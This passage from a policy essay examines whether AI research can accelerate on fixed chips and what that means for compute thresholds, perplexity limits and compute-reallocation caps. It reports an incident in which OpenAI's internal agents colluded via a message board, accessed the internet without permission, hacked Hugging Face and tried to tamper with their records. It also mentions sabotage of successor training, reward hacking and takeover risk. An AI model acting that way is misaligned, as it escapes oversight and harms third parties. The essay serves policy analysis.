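Some researchers have drawn conclusions about fixed chips anyway. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: a more capable model provides more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed.

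On the second step, he argues that extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress without computation running short. This would rule out the view that the supply of chips sets the maximum pace of progress, but not a later shortage, and he still thinks an intelligence explosion may or may not happen. His argument assumes that only the growth of labour accelerated. If the growth of experiment compute accelerated too, Anthropic's record does not show what extra labour could have achieved by itself, and even the view that chip supply sets the maximum pace could still be right.

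### Data that would separate AI's help from new chips

The most useful missing figure is how much compute Anthropic used for experiments each month from March 2024 onwards. Suppose the pace of software progress tripled. In Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labour must have risen about 7.4-fold (3^(1/0.55)). If experiment compute also tripled relative to that trend, labour rose only threefold. Finding that compute had stayed on trend would be good evidence that thinking can replace many experiments, but finding that it had tripled would leave the question open.

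Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates computation and has provided one snapshot. Outsiders would need the whole series to tell whether computation for experiments rose before, during or after the acceleration, and they would also need to know how much computation went to running AI agents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computation between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment.

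A company could also test its new methods on an old training budget. This would remove the direct effect of larger training runs, but not the effect of the chips used to discover the methods. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

The company could remove both effects by giving a research team a fixed amount of computation for several months while letting it use each new AI model. The limit would have to cover the AI agents as well as the experiments and training runs, and the team would have to discover its own improvements instead of borrowing them from colleagues with more chips. This would be a longer version of the randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill proposed. If the team's progress kept speeding up as the AI models improved, that would be the first direct evidence that a leading laboratory's feedback loop can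 strengthen on fixed hardware.

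## What the answer means for catastrophic risk and for limits on chips

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on limiting chips. Chip factories and data centres take years to build and are hard to hide. If each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting servers and cooling, the company needs some 140 megawatts. Better software needs no new buildings or power lines, and a company can copy it to its existing machines in days. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. If software alone can take AI to general intelligence, a government that counts only chips could miss the advance.

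The danger also depends on speed. If an AI took twenty years to become general on the same chips, people would have time to test it and write laws. Most of the risks below come from a software intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months or less. Limits on chips could fail whether progress is fast or slow.

### Dangers of very fast progress

Chan and colleagues argue that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, deliver and inject every dose of vaccine. The order of advances also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before anyone has good safeguards against misuse. In computer security, AI could speed up both attack and defence, but organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

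Chan and colleagues concede that the physical world might hold back dangerous technologies as well. Even superhuman systems may have to wait for experiments, regulators and supplies of special materials. Society also gets more time to respond if AI becomes superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general.

People could also lose control of the systems doing the research. As people do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company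 that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is strong evidence that agents can evade oversight together, but not that they could survive for long outside a company's machines. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up safety research.

The third danger is concentration of power. A country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to strike first. Inside a country, leaders who automate the work of the state need fewer people's cooperation, so they can seize or keep power more easily.

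Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI to other companies and countries could preserve some checks on power. Better software helps with this if it becomes public, because smaller developers can then train capable models, but it also makes those models available to more people who might misuse them. If one company keeps the methods secret, it gains the advantage and others can't catch up cheaply.

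### How software progress weakens a computation threshold

Some laws identify powerful models by the computation used to train them. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. But the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling. If it falls about sixfold a year, the rate that Chan and colleagues use, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years.

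The number of chips needed to train it in the same 29 days falls just as fast:

| Years from now | Training computation (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 23 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 4 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 0.6 megawatts |

Inspectors could hardly miss the first of these data centres, but the last would fit in part of an ordinary building. If progress is only threefold a year, the lower estimate, the model would still need about 11,000 chips after two years.

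The table probably exaggerates how quickly small developers can catch up by themselves. Some of the largest software gains depend on scale, so a developer with a small budget gets less from them. But a small developer can train on a larger model's output, and a threshold that counts only the small developer's own training run leaves out the computation behind that output.

Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP has already worried supporters of chip monitoring. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public and rely on inspectors to monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computation than the plan's designers thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. One commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause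 could not last as long.

Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a model at its level would still take 10^26 FLOP. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, it would take less than 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months.

### What the laws do about it

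The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities. The second power is the better protection if capable models come to need less computation, but officials have to learn that such a model exists before they can designate it.

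California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Starting in January 2027, a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below the threshold if each were counted separately. But a company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, so the law would still apply to Anthropic as a company.

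*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from larger ones, which would have closed part of the gap left by counting only the final training run. Later amendments brought New York's law closer to California's.

Lowering a threshold every year would keep old capabilities covered, but it would also cover more and more small developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a related objection to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he thought the cutoff would burden smaller companies and estimated that it was about 100 times below the computation used for leading models. Kaplan's disclosure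 four days later suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for many leading models.

A law can also set a threshold for the developer's size. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. The bill would exempt small developers, and a large company could not avoid it by training its next model more efficiently. It would not cover a small group that had copied or stolen the methods.

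### Reporting on automated research

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how far AI companies have automated their own research. The reports would cover the share of research that AI contributes, gains in algorithmic efficiency, how people supervise the systems and any incidents inside the company. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures to report. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to companies based on how good their systems are at AI research, so that the rules would not become obsolete as training got cheaper.

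California's SB 53 is a starting point because it lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. Singer and colleagues say that the state will still have to respond to recursive self-improvement. In August, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

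Reporting relies less than any other proposal on a view about experiment compute. Chan and colleagues ask for figures on how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems, which are needed to find out whether experiments are a bottleneck. If they are not, the reports might arrive too late. Chan and colleagues use a tenfold acceleration as an illustration. At that speed, a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks, so a quarterly report would cover about two and a half years of such progress.

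For this reason they want governments to prepare stronger measures, such as placing outside auditors in AI companies, pausing particular research workloads and limiting how fast capabilities may rise. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed rule by slowing every company except one it favours.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next token after pretraining, and a model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity:

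perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

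Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Companies could get around a limit on computation by training more efficiently, but this would also lower the loss, so Pachocki's limit would still apply. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers a limit based on perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, to one based on computation alone.

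Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their figures are not comparable. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

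Kaplan is more worried that companies under such a limit would turn to reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained to get high scores can learn to cheat the scoring. Kaplan also expects companies to use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think outsiders could solve the problem of comparison by building a shared test set. They worry more that companies could game the limit. For example, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that further training could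 turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

The limit doesn't depend on experiment compute being scarce, because it applies to the finished model however the company found its methods. But companies can keep experimenting under it. If experiments are the bottleneck, companies can speed up the search for new methods by using chips that would have gone to a larger pretraining run. Automated researchers will find those methods anyway if thinking can replace experiments. If software became six times as efficient during a year under the limit, a company's next training run after the limit ended could use six times as much effective compute with no new chips. The methods might also spread through theft or leaks before then.

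Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from the later jump. They would like it much better if it also restricted the search for new pretraining algorithms.

### Moving computation away from capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit what companies do with their chips instead of how many they have. Their plan works as follows:

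1. A company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. People and AI systems classify each job according to whether it could make AI more capable. Experiments, training and the agents that help with them all count.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.
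5. The company moves computation from capabilities research to customers and safety work until it meets an agreed cap.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company starts by using 66 percent of its computation for capabilities. In their blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

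The plan assumes that computation is a major input to research. Cutting its share from 66 to 15 percent is a 4.4-fold reduction. The formula used earlier for combining labour and computation, with equal weights and no change in labour, shows what that would do to the pace of software progress:

| How well thinking can replace computation | Elasticity of substitution | Pace after the cut |
|---|---|---|
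| Easily | 2.58 | 56% |
| Partly | 1 | 48% |
| Poorly | 0.71 | 43% |
| Not at all | 0 | 23% |

The cut would slow research considerably even if thinking can easily replace experiments. It would slow research more where AI does most of the research, because the cap also limits the compute that runs the AI agents. If experiments and research labour both fell 4.4-fold, research would slow to 23 percent of its previous pace, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

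It is less certain that the slowdown would last. More efficient software lets a company run more agents, and perhaps more experiments, under the same cap. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, it makes up for a 4.4-fold loss in about ten months, though the cap would also slow that recovery. If useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, better software does not make up for the lost experiments, and the cap stays effective for longer.

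Cheating is a more immediate problem. A company might use chips that belong to somebody else, or classify capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method of checking. They argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent, which is still large compared with a cap of 15 percent.

SB 27 would make a cap of this kind compulsory from April 2027 and require companies to wait before using a new model to automate their own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Mowshowitz also endorses it in *RTFB* (2026), but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

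The delay and the cap affect different parts of the feedback loop. The delay postpones the extra research labour that a better model would provide, so it slows progress most if companies are short of labour. If they are short of experiments instead, better AI researchers would have added little during the delay anyway, and most of the slowdown would come from the cap.
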